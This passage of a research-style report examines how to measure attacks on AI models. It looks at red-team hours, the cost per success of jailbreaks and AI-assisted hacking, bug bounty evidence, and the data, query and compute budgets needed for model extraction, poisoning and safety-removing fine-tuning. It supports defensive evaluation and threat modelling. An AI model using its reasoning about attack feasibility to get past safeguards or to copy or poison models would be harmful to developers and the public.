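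Seven hours is still not much time. An amateur attacker, in RAND's terms, has several days, but lacks the experts' skill.

### Attacks that never succeed before the study ends

When red-teamers stop without success, nobody knows how long they would have needed to succeed. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They use survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that treats such a patient as having survived at least until then.

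Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to adversarial examples in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*. Here, survival means that a model still classifies an altered picture correctly. If T is the time at which the model first misclassifies the picture, the survival function S(t) is the probability that T is at least t. The area under S(t), from zero to the longest time observed, estimates the average survival time.

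Suppose an attack succeeds on three pictures after 1, 2 and 4 seconds, and the researcher stops working on a fourth after 10 seconds. The area under the curve is (1 + 2 + 4 + 10)/4 = 4.25 seconds. The true average is higher, but the data don't show by how much. If the researcher had waited 100 seconds without success, the estimate would have been 26.75 seconds. The estimate can therefore depend more on when the researcher stops than on the successful attacks, so a report of red-team hours should state when each tester stopped.

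Meyers and colleagues then divide the time needed for training by the expected survival time:

C = t_train / E[T]

Here t_train is the training time per example and E[T] is the average time to a successful attack on one example. If C is much larger than 1, they call the model broken, because attacking an example takes much less time than training on one.

They tested image classifiers with 18 to 152 layers on three standard datasets, with four simple defences and six types of attack. Each attack ran on 100 pictures, and they repeated the experiments with ten random splits of the data. They fitted formulas that predict the survival time from properties such as the number of layers and the length of training. Their preferred formula scored 0.92 for ranking survival times, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

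No defence was consistently better than using none. Deeper models lasted slightly longer under attack, but mostly because they took longer to process each picture, which slows any attack that has to run the model. Their training time rose much more than their survival time, and the smallest model often had the best ratio of survival time to training time. Every model did very badly against the two simplest attacks that use the model's weights.

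The ratio C compares the two sides' costs but does not show whether an attack is feasible. Suppose training takes two hours on 48,000 pictures, or 0.15 seconds per picture, and an attack takes 3 seconds. C is then 0.05, which looks good for the defender, even though any attacker can spend 3 seconds. Using the whole two hours of training instead gives a ratio of 2,400. Meyers and colleagues refer to the whole training run when they point out that training takes hours and an attack takes seconds, but their formula uses the time per picture.

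C also falls if the developer trains the same model with fewer passes through the data and the survival time stays the same. A slow defence raises C even if it works. Meyers and colleagues left out adversarial training, the method that Howe and colleagues studied, because it takes longer to run. They argue that even a defence that stopped 99% of attacks would reduce C by a factor of only about 100.

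Both times in the ratio are machine times, so they depend on the hardware. A follow-up by the same researchers, *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024), compared several types of graphics processor. Newer and more powerful ones shortened training, but the extra money and electricity they required far outweighed the small gains in accuracy. A ratio measured on one machine may therefore not hold on another.

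The statistical method is more widely useful than the ratio. It could also describe human red-teamers, with each tester's hours and skill as inputs. Testers who failed would be counted as needing at least the hours they spent. This would use more evidence than a single total such as 3,000 hours.

### From hours to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) shows how a developer could base one on the effort needed to evade its safeguards. The developer first estimates this effort by having a red team attack the safeguards. It then enters the estimate into a model of how many people the extra effort would deter, and calculates how much risk remains.

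Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model. If getting past its safeguards takes an hour, 300 persist until they succeed, and if it takes 40 hours, 15 do. If one in a hundred of those who succeed causes serious harm, the longer time reduces the expected number of such cases from 3 a year to 0.15. The developer can compare that figure with the risk it is prepared to accept.

This calculation converts red-team hours into an expected number of cases a year, but the result depends mostly on how many people would persist, which the red team doesn't measure. Red-team members are paid or rewarded, work legally and can stop when they like, while a person with a strong motive may carry on for months. If real attackers are more skilled than the testers and need only 5 hours, and 120 of them persist, the expected number of cases is 1.2 a year, eight times the developer's estimate.

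An attacker may also use language models to write and test prompts. An attack that takes an expert 40 hours might then take 4 hours of the expert's time and a day of machine time, so the requirement in person-hours would fall by 90% without any change to the safeguards. CCMB describes an older version of this problem, in which people with little expertise can use an attack tool once somebody distributes it. RAND's categories have the same problem because they assume a fixed number of people, and the figures were the same in 2026 as in 2024.

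A developer can respond by giving its red team the same tools and repeating the test as the tools improve. Clymer and colleagues designed their procedure to estimate risk continuously after release. A new jailbreak or a faster method would raise the estimate and prompt the developer to act, but only if the developer notices it.

Automation also increases some requirements. A program that tries thousands of prompts saves the attacker's time but sends many more queries, which a provider can detect and block. Attacks on a hosted model may then be limited by queries rather than by people. If the model's weights are published, the attacker can run it without a provider monitoring the queries, so automation saves person-hours without the risk of being blocked.

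## Money and the cost of one success

Automating an attack saves an expert's hours but uses more queries and processor time. To tell whether that makes the attack cheaper, an analyst needs to measure all three in one unit, usually money. Converting a resource into money requires a market price at which the attacker can buy it.

The table converts the requirements of an imaginary attempt to copy an image classifier, using invented prices.

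| Resource | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 50,000 | $1 per thousand | $50 |
| Processor time | 40 GPU-hours | $2 per hour | $80 |
| Labeled examples | 5,000 | $0.10 each | $500 |
| Skilled work | 20 hours | $50 per hour | $1,000 |
| Total | | | $1,630 |

Someone who counted only queries would have measured 3% of the cost. But the total applies only if all four resources are for sale. If the examples must be hospital records that no hospital will sell, the attacker can't carry out the attack for $1,630, or perhaps for any sum. A purchase that once worked can also stop working. The $60 worth of expired domains from 2023 is now useless against anyone who checks image hashes.

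### Cheap successes at low success rates

Many attacks fail most of the time, so the price of one attempt is not the price of a success. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance of working, then

expected cost per success = c/p + F/n

Here c is the cost of an attempt and p is its probability of success, so an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. F is any fixed cost, such as building a tool, and n is the number of successes that share it.

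Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, argues in *When Success Rates Mislead* that evaluators should report the cost of one success alongside the success rate. At $2 an attempt, an attack that works 1% of the time costs $200 per success on average, which many criminals can afford, even though a 1% success rate sounds like near-total failure.

Irregular reports the measured cost of a success on two challenges. A leading model solved the first, which was about a misused encryption scheme, in 1.7% of runs. The runs cost $3.81 each on average, so a success cost $224. The second challenge was longer and involved moving through a network. It had a success rate of 4.16% at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success.

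The successful runs in the second challenge cost only $7.15 each because the model stopped when it reached the goal, whereas failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 steps. Quoting $7.15 as the price of the attack would leave out the cost of the failed runs. But $965 per success may be too high an estimate for an attacker who gives up sooner. If every successful run had finished for $10 or less, stopping all runs at $10 would cut the cost per success to $240 or less.

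The estimates may also rest on very few successes. Irregular does not give the number of runs, but one success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. In that case, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be between $190 and $38,000.

For challenges that a model never solves, Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before stopping. That figure gives a lower limit on the cost of a success. After N independent failures, the probability of success per attempt is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so a success costs at least about a third of the total spent. The lower limit is about $3,300 for a test that stopped after $10,000, and 67 cents for one that stopped after $2.

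All of these costs are averages. An attacker who pays $2 per attempt, with a 1% chance of success each time, has a 37% chance of having no success after spending $200 on 100 attempts. To be 95% sure of at least one success, the attacker has to budget for 299 attempts, or $598.

The fixed cost matters most to attackers who need only one success. If the attack above also requires a $5,000 tool, the first success costs $5,200 on average. Over 100 successes, the tool adds $50 to the cost of each, bringing the average to $250.

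### The price of being caught

The $200 assumes that failures have no consequences, although on a hosted model they can cost the attacker an account. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of losing the account and a new account costs $20, the calculation becomes:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per success | 1 ÷ 0.01 | 100 |
| Failures among them | 100 − 1 | 99 |
| Accounts lost | 99 × 0.05 | 4.95 |
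| Accounts needed, including the one that succeeds | 4.95 + 1 | 5.95 |
| Cost of the attempts | 100 × $2 | $200 |
| Cost of the accounts | 5.95 × $20 | $119 |
| Expected cost of one success | $200 + $119 | $319 |

Doubling the chance of detection to 10% would raise the total to $418. Halving the success rate to 0.5% would raise it to $619, because the attacker would pay for twice as many attempts and lose about twice as many accounts. At these prices, a defender gains more from halving the success rate.

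The calculation also assumes that a new account restores the attacker's original chances. But failures may alert the defender, who may then fix the weakness permanently, after which spending more money won't help. If each failure has a 5% chance of leading to such a fix, the attacker succeeds before the fix only 17% of the time. The attacker spends $34 on average, because most campaigns end early. Across many targets, the cost per success is still $200, but an attacker who needs one particular target has an 83% chance of failing.

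A success rate of 1% might mean that the attack always works on one system in a hundred and never works on the other 99. An attacker who will take any victim can then try each system once and pay an average of $200 per success, but an attacker with one chosen target gains nothing by repeating the attempt. Attackers may also learn from their failures. If the chance of success rises from 1% to 2% after 20 failed attempts, the expected cost of one success falls from $200 to about $118.

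Irregular therefore recommends using its cost measure to assess criminals who attack many targets and can retry with little risk. When a state targets one sensitive system and exposure would have serious consequences, Irregular considers the chance of succeeding within a few attempts more important than the cost.

### What a reward reveals about cost

A company can offer money for a successful attack and see whether anyone accepts, instead of adding up an attacker's expenses. Schechter (2002) proposed such offers in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* as a way to measure a system's cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness in it.

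A claimed reward sets an upper bound on the cost to break a system. If a tester hands over a working attack for $5,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price. To establish a lower bound, the developer offers a reward for every new weakness and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another weakness for less than the reward would profit by reporting it, so the cost to break should now be at least the reward. Schechter also suggests starting with a low reward and raising it over time. The tester who can find a weakness most cheaply can't hold out for much more than their own cost, because the next-cheapest tester would claim the reward first.

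AI companies now offer such rewards, called bug bounties, for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a reward of up to $15,000 in the two-month test where 183 people spent about 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By Schechter's reasoning, one should have cost at least $15,000.

A reward can go unclaimed even when a jailbreak costs less than the reward, because testers don't know beforehand whether they will succeed. Suppose the reward is $15,000 and a jailbreak takes 100 hours of work, worth $5,000 at $50 an hour. A tester who sees only a one-in-five chance of finding it in that time expects to earn $3,000 and stays away. Some capable people may also never hear of the program, or may get a better offer from a criminal.

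However, an unclaimed bounty can represent far more work than the reward would pay for. At $50 an hour, the 3,000 hours were worth $150,000, ten times the maximum reward. Many participants evidently had reasons besides money, so the hours and skills of those who tried are better evidence than the size of the prize.

All four successes in Anthropic's public test came on the last two of its seven days. If the test had ended on the fifth day, the same safeguards would have had no recorded failures, so whether a reward goes unclaimed can depend heavily on the closing date. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total, including a $20,000 prize for the universal jailbreak.

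The $20,000 is an upper bound only under the conditions of the test. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left its safeguards unchanged, although on a live service it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weakness.

A bounty puts a price on a precisely defined event. For GPT-5, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to ten forbidden questions, but $10,000 to the first team to do it with several jailbreaks. An attacker who wants the answers may not care whether it takes one prompt or several. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in one product, with five questions, and accepted participants by application. If nobody wins, people OpenAI turned away might still have succeeded, or an attack through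 another product might have worked.

Companies and testers can also disagree about whether an attack has succeeded. Kovacs, an editor at the news site SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's claim to have bypassed its model Fable 5 and rejected it. The company concluded that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

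A higher reward does not show that a system has become harder to break, because a company may raise rewards simply to attract more testers. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 in July, for both the new model GPT-5.6 and the existing GPT-5.5. The announcement could not have made GPT-5.5 twice as secure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports a larger increase for flaws in the company's ordinary software, where the midpoints of the reward ranges more than quadrupled on average.

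Finding a universal jailbreak is also a fixed cost, since the finder can reuse it or pass it on. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a strategy of making such jailbreaks "very expensive to produce" and monitoring use to shut them down quickly. A quick shutdown spreads the cost over fewer successes. A jailbreak that costs $50,000 to find adds $50 to the cost of each success if it works 1,000 times, but $10,000 if Anthropic stops it after five. Anthropic expects somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak for any current model, so it can't rely on the initial cost alone.

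### When an affordable attack is not worth making

An attacker who can afford $319 still has no financial reason to spend it on something worth $100. Schechter reasons that a system costing $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An analyst therefore has to compare the cost per success with the gain per success, and with the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same thing.

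*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) uses this comparison to argue that most companies should not build models specially hardened against attack. Someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis would find it easier to alter the patient's written record than to fool a model with a subtly altered scan. A thief could copy a translation service by querying it, but Raff and colleagues calculate that covering more than 100 languages would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times, which would leave little advantage over building a new service.

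Hardening, by contrast, has a definite price. Raff and colleagues put the extra computation for training at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount, and hardened models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. They work out how many more mistakes a company should accept, ignoring the cost of training. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, while a hardened model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. If an attack that succeeds costs the company as much as an ordinary mistake, then

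acceptable loss of accuracy = accuracy of the ordinary model × share of inputs that are attacks

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the attacks can lower its accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%. A hardened model would need to be at least that accurate to be worth using.

Raff and colleagues point out that the two costs are rarely equal. A bank can often recover a loan that its model approved by mistake, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss in their equation rises from 0.95 to 8.7 percentage points. At 100 times, it is about 48 points, and almost any hardened model would be worth having if training were free. The recommendation depends heavily on a ratio that each company must estimate for itself.

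They also make exceptions for governments, banks and suppliers whose models end up in other companies' products. In one of their eight case studies, which covered an antivirus program, they found hardening to be one of the few workable defences because anyone could buy the program and study it at home. They also expect attacks on models to become the easiest option left for attackers as companies fix their ordinary security problems.

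Two further weaknesses are harder to repair. The formula treats the share of attacks as fixed, but attackers respond to costs, so a company that sees few attacks today could see many once a cheap tool appears. The wider conclusions also rest on a table of attack types whose values the researchers assigned by judgment. They rate the probability of poisoning as close to zero and doubt that model theft is worthwhile when a thief could build a model instead. Anthropic has accused three companies of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is correct, it is evidence that some firms compared theft with building a model and decided theft was worthwhile.

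### Why dollar figures age

An attack that relies on a language model gets cheaper as models get cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and three standard tests of science questions, mathematics and programming. They calculated the price of running a whole test because newer models often cost less per token but write more tokens.

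At that rate, the $200 of attempts in the detection example would cost $20 to $40 a year later, if the price of being able to carry out the attack falls as fast as the price of reaching a given test score. The accounts lost to detection would still cost $119. The expected cost of a success would fall from $319 to between $139 and $159, and detection would account for most of it, up from just over a third.

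The factor of 5 to 10 is uncertain. On the science test, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The programming test is the closest of the three to hacking, but it had so little data that its results are compatible with no fall in price. But running the best model available became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, so attacks may become more expensive for an attacker who always needs the newest model.

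The dollar cost of an attack defined by a fixed amount of computation falls more slowly than the cost of one defined by model runs of a given quality. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given level of hardware performance falls by 30% a year. They attribute most of the remaining decline in the cost of model runs to more efficient models and some to competition between sellers. After a year, a search that used $1,000 worth of FLOPs would still cost about $700 if nobody improved the method, while $1,000 worth of model runs would cost $100 or $200 at the same quality. Irregular recommends repeating tests regularly or reporting token counts next to dollar costs, so that readers can apply current prices.

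Some attackers do not pay current prices. A state may already own the data centre, employ the hackers on fixed salaries and be able to order a company to hand over records that nobody sells. An extra attempt then costs it little more than electricity and staff time. But a state can also face higher prices than an ordinary customer, for instance if suppliers refuse to sell to it and it has to use intermediaries. RAND assumes the most capable states can spend up to $1 billion on a single operation, and it is hard to tell from a budget of that size whether a cost of $319 or $319,000 would deter them. The limit is more likely to be the number of trusted specialists, or how many failures the state can risk before the target notices.

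## When a count of data points is a valid proxy for feasibility

If an experiment shows that an attack works with n data points, an analyst may conclude that an attacker can carry it out if and only if they can obtain at least n. The analyst is then using the count as a proxy for feasibility, which is harder to measure. The data points may be examples the attacker trains on, documents in someone else's training set, or answers from a hosted model.

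This reasoning relies on five premises:

1. Data is the binding constraint, so the attacker runs out of it before anything else.
2. Data points are interchangeable, so any n of them will do.
3. Success rises with the count.
4. The known requirement is close to the smallest number that would work.
5. The attacker can't turn other resources into data.

### Data as the scarcest resource

There is a good argument for counting data when the attacker has a model's weights. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the compute, code and expertise to run more, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. Specialised data can be much harder to get. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for making WMDP, a collection of texts and test questions about dangerous subjects. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 34 GPU-hours of their longest attack would cost $68. (The $200,000 also paid for the test questions,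 which an attacker wouldn't need.)

Data is not always the limiting factor for an attacker. Ten harmful examples, which anyone could write, were enough to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In exact extraction, an attacker can finish querying the model long before finishing the calculation.

Whether data is the binding constraint depends on both the attack and the attacker. To find out, an analyst has to compare how much of each resource the attack requires with how much the attacker has. Counting only data points is meant to avoid that work, so it helps only if the result of one comparison carries over to similar cases. For example, if data is the scarcest resource for one small firm that fine-tunes models, it probably is for similar firms.

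### Equal counts of unequal data

Two attacks can each need 5,000 examples and still differ greatly in feasibility. Suppose one uses product reviews, which anyone can download in minutes, and the other uses a bank's records of confirmed fraud, which exist only on the bank's servers. Most outsiders can't get any of the fraud records, so the second attack would be infeasible for them even if it needed only 50. If the first attack needed 500,000 reviews, the download would just take longer.

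An analyst can solve the problem in this case by specifying the kind of data, such as "5,000 fraud records", but data points of the same kind can still differ greatly in how much they help.

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of copying image classifiers with 10,000 queries each. One target was a pretrained model adapted with LoRA, which recognised 200 bird species with 88.1% accuracy. The attacker adapted either the same pretrained model or a different one.

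| Source of the pictures sent to the target | Copy's accuracy, same pretrained model | Copy's accuracy, different pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| A generator that the attack trains as it goes | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Selected from 3 million web pictures (three methods) | 71.0–72.3% | 6.8–17.6% |
| Generated from the species' names | 75.4% | 45.7% |
| Generated from the names, with queries reserved for uncertain cases | 73.2% | 50.1% |

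Random guessing among 200 species would score 0.5%, so the same 10,000 queries produced anything from a useless copy to one that was right half the time, depending on the pretrained model. The pretrained model mattered as much as the pictures, since the web pictures gave about 71% with one model and at most 18% with the other.

The figure of 10,000 also leaves out some of the data. The three methods that used web pictures had 3 million to choose from. The method in the last row also trained on generated pictures that it labeled without querying the target. *StolenLoRA* reports in its abstract a success rate of up to 96.6%, "even in cross-backbone scenarios", meaning with a different pretrained model. That figure is the copy's accuracy divided by the target's, and the results show that it comes from an attack with the same pretrained model. With a different one, the highest ratio was 76.1%.

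### Whether more data brings more success

More data usually helps a model learn, but the gains tend to shrink. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) copied a CIFAR-10 image classifier. Raising the number of queries from 10,000 to 200,000 raised the copy's accuracy from 84.2% to 87.8%. An attacker satisfied with 84% therefore needs a twentieth as many queries as one who wants 87.8%, so the number of queries required depends on the chosen level of success.

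Attack success can also fall as the count rises, as it did when Clarke and colleagues poisoned every list in a training set. But an attacker who controls the training set can leave out surplus examples, so a decline at high counts offers little protection. The main risk is that researchers who test only the largest count will see the attack fail and wrongly assume that smaller counts would fail too.

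### The smallest number anyone has found

Cryptographers judge ciphers by the best known attack, which is reasonable when many skilled people have spent years looking for a better one. Few attacks on machine-learning models have had that much scrutiny, and their known requirements can fall quickly.

The number of queries an attack needs can fall as researchers find better methods. Attackers without real pictures usually needed millions of queries to copy an image classifier, partly because they had to train a picture generator from scratch. In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) started with a pretrained generator. With 2,000 queries, their copy agreed with a classifier of house-number photographs 52.1% of the time, over 16% better than earlier methods. The copy still disagreed on nearly half of the digits, so 2,000 queries are not enough for a good one, but a threat model based on the assumption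 that attackers learn nothing from 2,000 queries would be out of date. The number needed can also rise when defences improve. They also report that a detector that looks for patterns over time reduced their attack's success rate to 21.6%.

Data requirements also fall because models improve. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training signal for single skills from models of chess, the board game Othello, molecular formulas, bracket languages and web text. When later trained on the withheld data, the models learned the skill from a small fraction of the data that an untrained model needed. That fraction shrank as the models progressed on everything else. A 7-billion-parameter model regained a withheld programming language in the same way.

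Suppose an untrained model needs 100,000 examples to learn a harmful skill, this year's released model needs 5% of that (5,000), and next year's needs 2% (2,000). An attacker with 3,000 examples has too few for this year's model but enough for next year's, even if the attacker collects no more data and nobody invents a better attack.

Marosi and Antal also tested an equally difficult control rule, which the models learned much more slowly. This suggests that general progress helps models learn skills connected to the rest of their training data more than it helps them learn arbitrary facts. The number of chemistry texts required may therefore fall from year to year, while the number of examples required for a company's internal codes may not.

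A proven minimum number of data points would remove the uncertainty about whether a better method could use fewer. Suppose a filter answers only "allowed" or "blocked", and its owner set 1,000 independent yes-or-no decisions in it by tossing a coin for each. Each answer reveals at most one bit, so no attacker can reliably recover all 1,000 decisions from fewer than 1,000 answers. Such proofs are rare for real attacks because an attacker seldom needs to recover everything, and most of what a model has learned is far from random.

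### Paying for data with computation

The rival firm in the first section had 800 of the 5,000 data points it needed, but a thousand times the necessary compute. Suppose it uses a language model with 8 billion parameters to write the missing 4,200 examples, at 500 tokens each. At two operations per parameter per token, one example takes 8 × 10^12 FLOP and all 4,200 take 3.4 × 10^16. If only one draft in a hundred is usable, the total rises to 3.4 × 10^18. Generating the data and running the attack, which itself takes 10^18 FLOP, would together use less than 0.5% of the firm's 10^21 FLOP.

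Generating more data points may make the attack feasible if 800 was all the firm could write or collect, but it doesn't help if 800 was all the firm could get into the target's training set.

*CamoDocs* (2026) describes an attack on language models that look up documents before answering, and shows that writing the attacker's documents can be cheap. For each question the attacker targets, two calls to a small commercial model produce all the drafts, and further computation adjusts their wording. But the attacker must still get the documents into the collection that the victim's model searches, and making more calls doesn't help with that.

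The generated examples also have to work as well as real ones. To test this, Shi and colleagues used an image generator to produce 200,000 pictures from the names of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. They trained a copy of the target model on these pictures, then refined it with the target's answers. The target was about 93% accurate.

| Training before any queries | Queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
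| 200,000 generated pictures | 0 | 80.6% |
| 200,000 generated pictures | 5,000 | 81.5% |
| 200,000 generated pictures | 200,000 | 87.9% |
| None | 5,000 | 47.9% |
| Five earlier methods | 5,000 | 10.5–12.6% |

The paper gives 87% for 5,000 queries in one place but 81.5% in its results table. The earlier methods did little better than guessing, though 5,000 queries is a harsh test for methods that normally use millions. Shi and colleagues also tested the earlier methods with up to 500,000 queries and report that those methods stayed at least 20.8 percentage points behind.

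Generated pictures supplied nearly all of the accuracy, and the first 5,000 queries added about one point. Blocking all queries would not have stopped someone who only wanted a decent classifier of these ten categories. However, an attacker who makes no queries has not copied anything. Models with accuracies of 80.6% and 93% agree on 74% to 88% of the test pictures, whether or not one is a copy of the other. An attacker who wants to reproduce the target's own mistakes still needs to query it.

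The generator took 50 steps to produce each picture. At an assumed two seconds per picture, generating 200,000 would take 111 GPU-hours. Shi and colleagues report a training time of ten minutes with 5,000 queries, but this covers only the final stage, when the copy is trained on the target's answers.

The generated data also depended on the knowledge that a pretrained generator brings from its own training data, and Oliynyk and colleagues describe this knowledge as a hidden contribution to the attack. Public generators have trained on many pictures of cats, ships and lorries, but on no bank's secret fraud records and probably few scans of rare diseases. They may also be weaker on fine distinctions, since the copies trained on generated pictures of birds reached at most 50% when the attacker started from a different pretrained model.

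Replacing real data can also increase the need for other resources. *Dagger* (2026), a paper on copying models that analyse networks of connected items, criticises an earlier attack that used no real data for taking a lot of computation, being unstable to train, risking detection and still needing a massive number of queries. *Dagger* promotes a rival method, which is a reason to stress these faults, but attacks on image classifiers had similar problems before pretrained generators.

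An attacker's shortage of data is strong evidence that an attack is infeasible when the data is secret and unlike anything public, or when someone else decides what enters the training set, but it is weak evidence when a public model can produce a reasonable substitute for the data.

### What a shortage shows and what a surplus shows

Concluding that an attack is infeasible because the attacker has too little data requires different premises from concluding that it is feasible because the attacker has enough.

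| Premise | Too little data, so infeasible | Enough data, so feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Data is the binding constraint | Not strictly needed | Needed, because a shortage of anything else would stop the attack |
| Data points are interchangeable | Needed, because fewer but better points might work | Needed, because the attacker's points may be worse than those in the experiment |
| Success rises with the count | Needed to infer that smaller numbers fail | Not needed if the attacker can leave out the surplus |
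| The known requirement is near the minimum | Needed | Not needed |
| Other resources cannot become data | Needed | Not needed |

A shortage of necessary data is enough to make an attack infeasible, whether or not compute is even scarcer. But a defender who wants to know what would make the attack feasible also needs to know whether compute is short. If the attacker is short of both, neither renting processors nor obtaining the data will be enough on its own.

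A shortage of data points rules out an attack only if the other four premises all hold. Together they amount to a claim about every method the attacker might use, including unpublished ones. Having enough data points can support the conclusion that one known method is feasible, but only if the attacker also has the access, compute, time and skill it needs. The student and the contractor in the first section had more than enough data points and still could not carry out the attack.

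The count is most clearly sufficient to judge feasibility when the attacker can't place any data points. Graf and colleagues found no way to place text in web archives through automated advertising. If that finding holds, a poisoning attack by this route is infeasible whether it needs 1 document or 250.

### The same test for compute and time

Compute satisfies some of the premises better than data does. Arithmetic operations are interchangeable, provided the attacker can perform them in a useful order. But success does not always rise with compute. When Shi and colleagues used their copies to make adversarial examples, the share that fooled the target rose during the first five passes through the generated pictures and then gradually fell, even though the copies' accuracy kept improving.

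The known compute requirement can also be far above the minimum. In exact extraction, a better algorithm reduced one step from an estimated two months to half a second. Compute is also usually the easiest resource to buy, so a shortage rarely stops an attacker with money for long.

A shortage of time rules out an attack more firmly when money can't shorten the delay. More processors can speed up a long computation if the work divides among them, but an attacker who has to wait for the target's next round of data collection can't make it happen sooner by spending more.

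As with data, having enough compute or time does not show that an attack is feasible. If an attack needs a thousand queries and the attacker may send only ten, a budget of 10^21 FLOP does not make it feasible.

The table compares the measures. The second column lists what has to stay the same for two figures to be comparable.

| Measure | What it holds constant | Who pays | How fast it ages | What it misses | Where it suits |
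|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples the attacker holds | Quality of the examples, starting model | The attacker | Quickly if better models need fewer examples or can generate them | Secrecy, compute, labels | Fine-tuning with data that nobody sells or can generate |
| Poison count | Goal, wording, training method | The attacker, through attempts to place the data | When developers change their training or filters | Failed placements, effect of clean data | Backdoors with rare triggers |
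| Poisoning rate | Mix of clean data | The attacker, who needs more examples as the set grows | As training sets grow | Absolute number of examples | Damage to average accuracy |
| Queries | Information in each answer, risk of each query | The attacker in fees and accounts, the provider in computation | With each better method or generator | Preparation, computation afterwards | Hosted models with enforced limits |
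| FLOP | Algorithm, but not hardware | Whoever runs the model | Slowly, until someone finds a better algorithm | Memory, access, data | Attacks on downloaded weights |
| Elapsed time | Hardware, number of workers | The attacker, by waiting | Quickly for computation, hardly at all for waits that the target sets | Cost of working in parallel | Systems that their owners replace or repair on a schedule |
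| Person-hours | Skill, tools | The people who do the work | Quickly as tools automate it | Luck, the most skilled attacker | Safeguards that people test by hand |
| Money | Prices | The attacker | Within months for model runs | Anything not for sale | Criminals who choose among many targets |

### Two attacks and four attackers

Suppose two attacks achieve the same goal against a hosted model. Attack A needs 1,000 queries and 10^21 FLOP, while attack B needs 10^6 queries and 10^15 FLOP. Neither attack needs less of both queries and compute.

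Four attackers each have 30 days. Each has either a data centre that performs 10^17 operations a second or a laptop that performs 10^11, and each queries either a strict provider that allows 100 queries a day or a lenient one that allows ten a second.

| Attacker | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre, strict limit | Feasible: 10 days of queries and 3 hours of computation | Infeasible: 27 years of queries |
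| Laptop, lenient limit | Infeasible: 317 years of computation | Feasible: 28 hours of queries and 3 hours of computation |
| Laptop, strict limit | Infeasible: 317 years of computation | Infeasible: 27 years of queries |
| Data centre, lenient limit | Feasible | Feasible |

An analyst who ranked the attacks by queries would call A the greater threat, and one who ranked them by compute would choose B. Each ranking is right for only one of the first two attackers.

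The attacker with a data centre and a lenient limit can choose the cheaper attack, but which attack is cheaper depends on the provider's prices. If a rented processor performs 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^21 FLOP cost about $5,560. At $1 per thousand queries, attack A costs about $5,560 in total and attack B about $1,000. At $10 per thousand, attack A costs about $5,570 and attack B $10,000. The two cost the same at about $5.56 per thousand queries.

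The attacker with a laptop and a strict limit can carry out neither attack, but could carry out attack A with $6,000 to rent processors. Even without that money, the attacker could use an unpublished attack that needs 3,000 queries and 10^16 FLOP, because the laptop would finish the computation in 28 hours.

Itzhakev and colleagues point out that defenders can send their own models unlimited queries, so attacks that need many queries are practical for them. Outsiders who want to avoid detection may prefer attacks that need few. A company may therefore test its model mainly with attack B, even though its strict query limit restricts outsiders to attack A.

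### A vector of requirements

A report on an attack should give a vector of requirements, which is a list with a separate amount for each resource, instead of one total. It should also describe the attacker it assumes and the search that the researchers made for cheaper attacks. Shi and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 might look like this:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Result | 81.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the target |
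| Access and knowledge | The target's label for each query, the names of the ten categories |
| Data | No real pictures, 200,000 generated ones |
| Queries | 5,000 |
| Ready-made models | A pretrained image generator |
| Compute | 50 generation steps for each picture, then ten minutes of training on one processor |
| Attacker assumed | Someone who can use an image generator and send 5,000 queries undetected |
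| Search | From 0 to 200,000 queries, several designs of target and copy, three random seeds |

A reader can use this list to compare each amount with a particular attacker's budget. If the list included only the 5,000 queries, a reader might assume that an attacker without a generator could carry out the same attack.

Many publications leave out much of this information. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and found that only a small fraction explicitly defined a threat model, and some of those did not follow it in their experiments. They recommend stating what data the attacker has, what the target returns, and which models were pretrained and on what data. They also recommend that the query total include any queries the attacker uses to label a separate set of examples for checking the copy.

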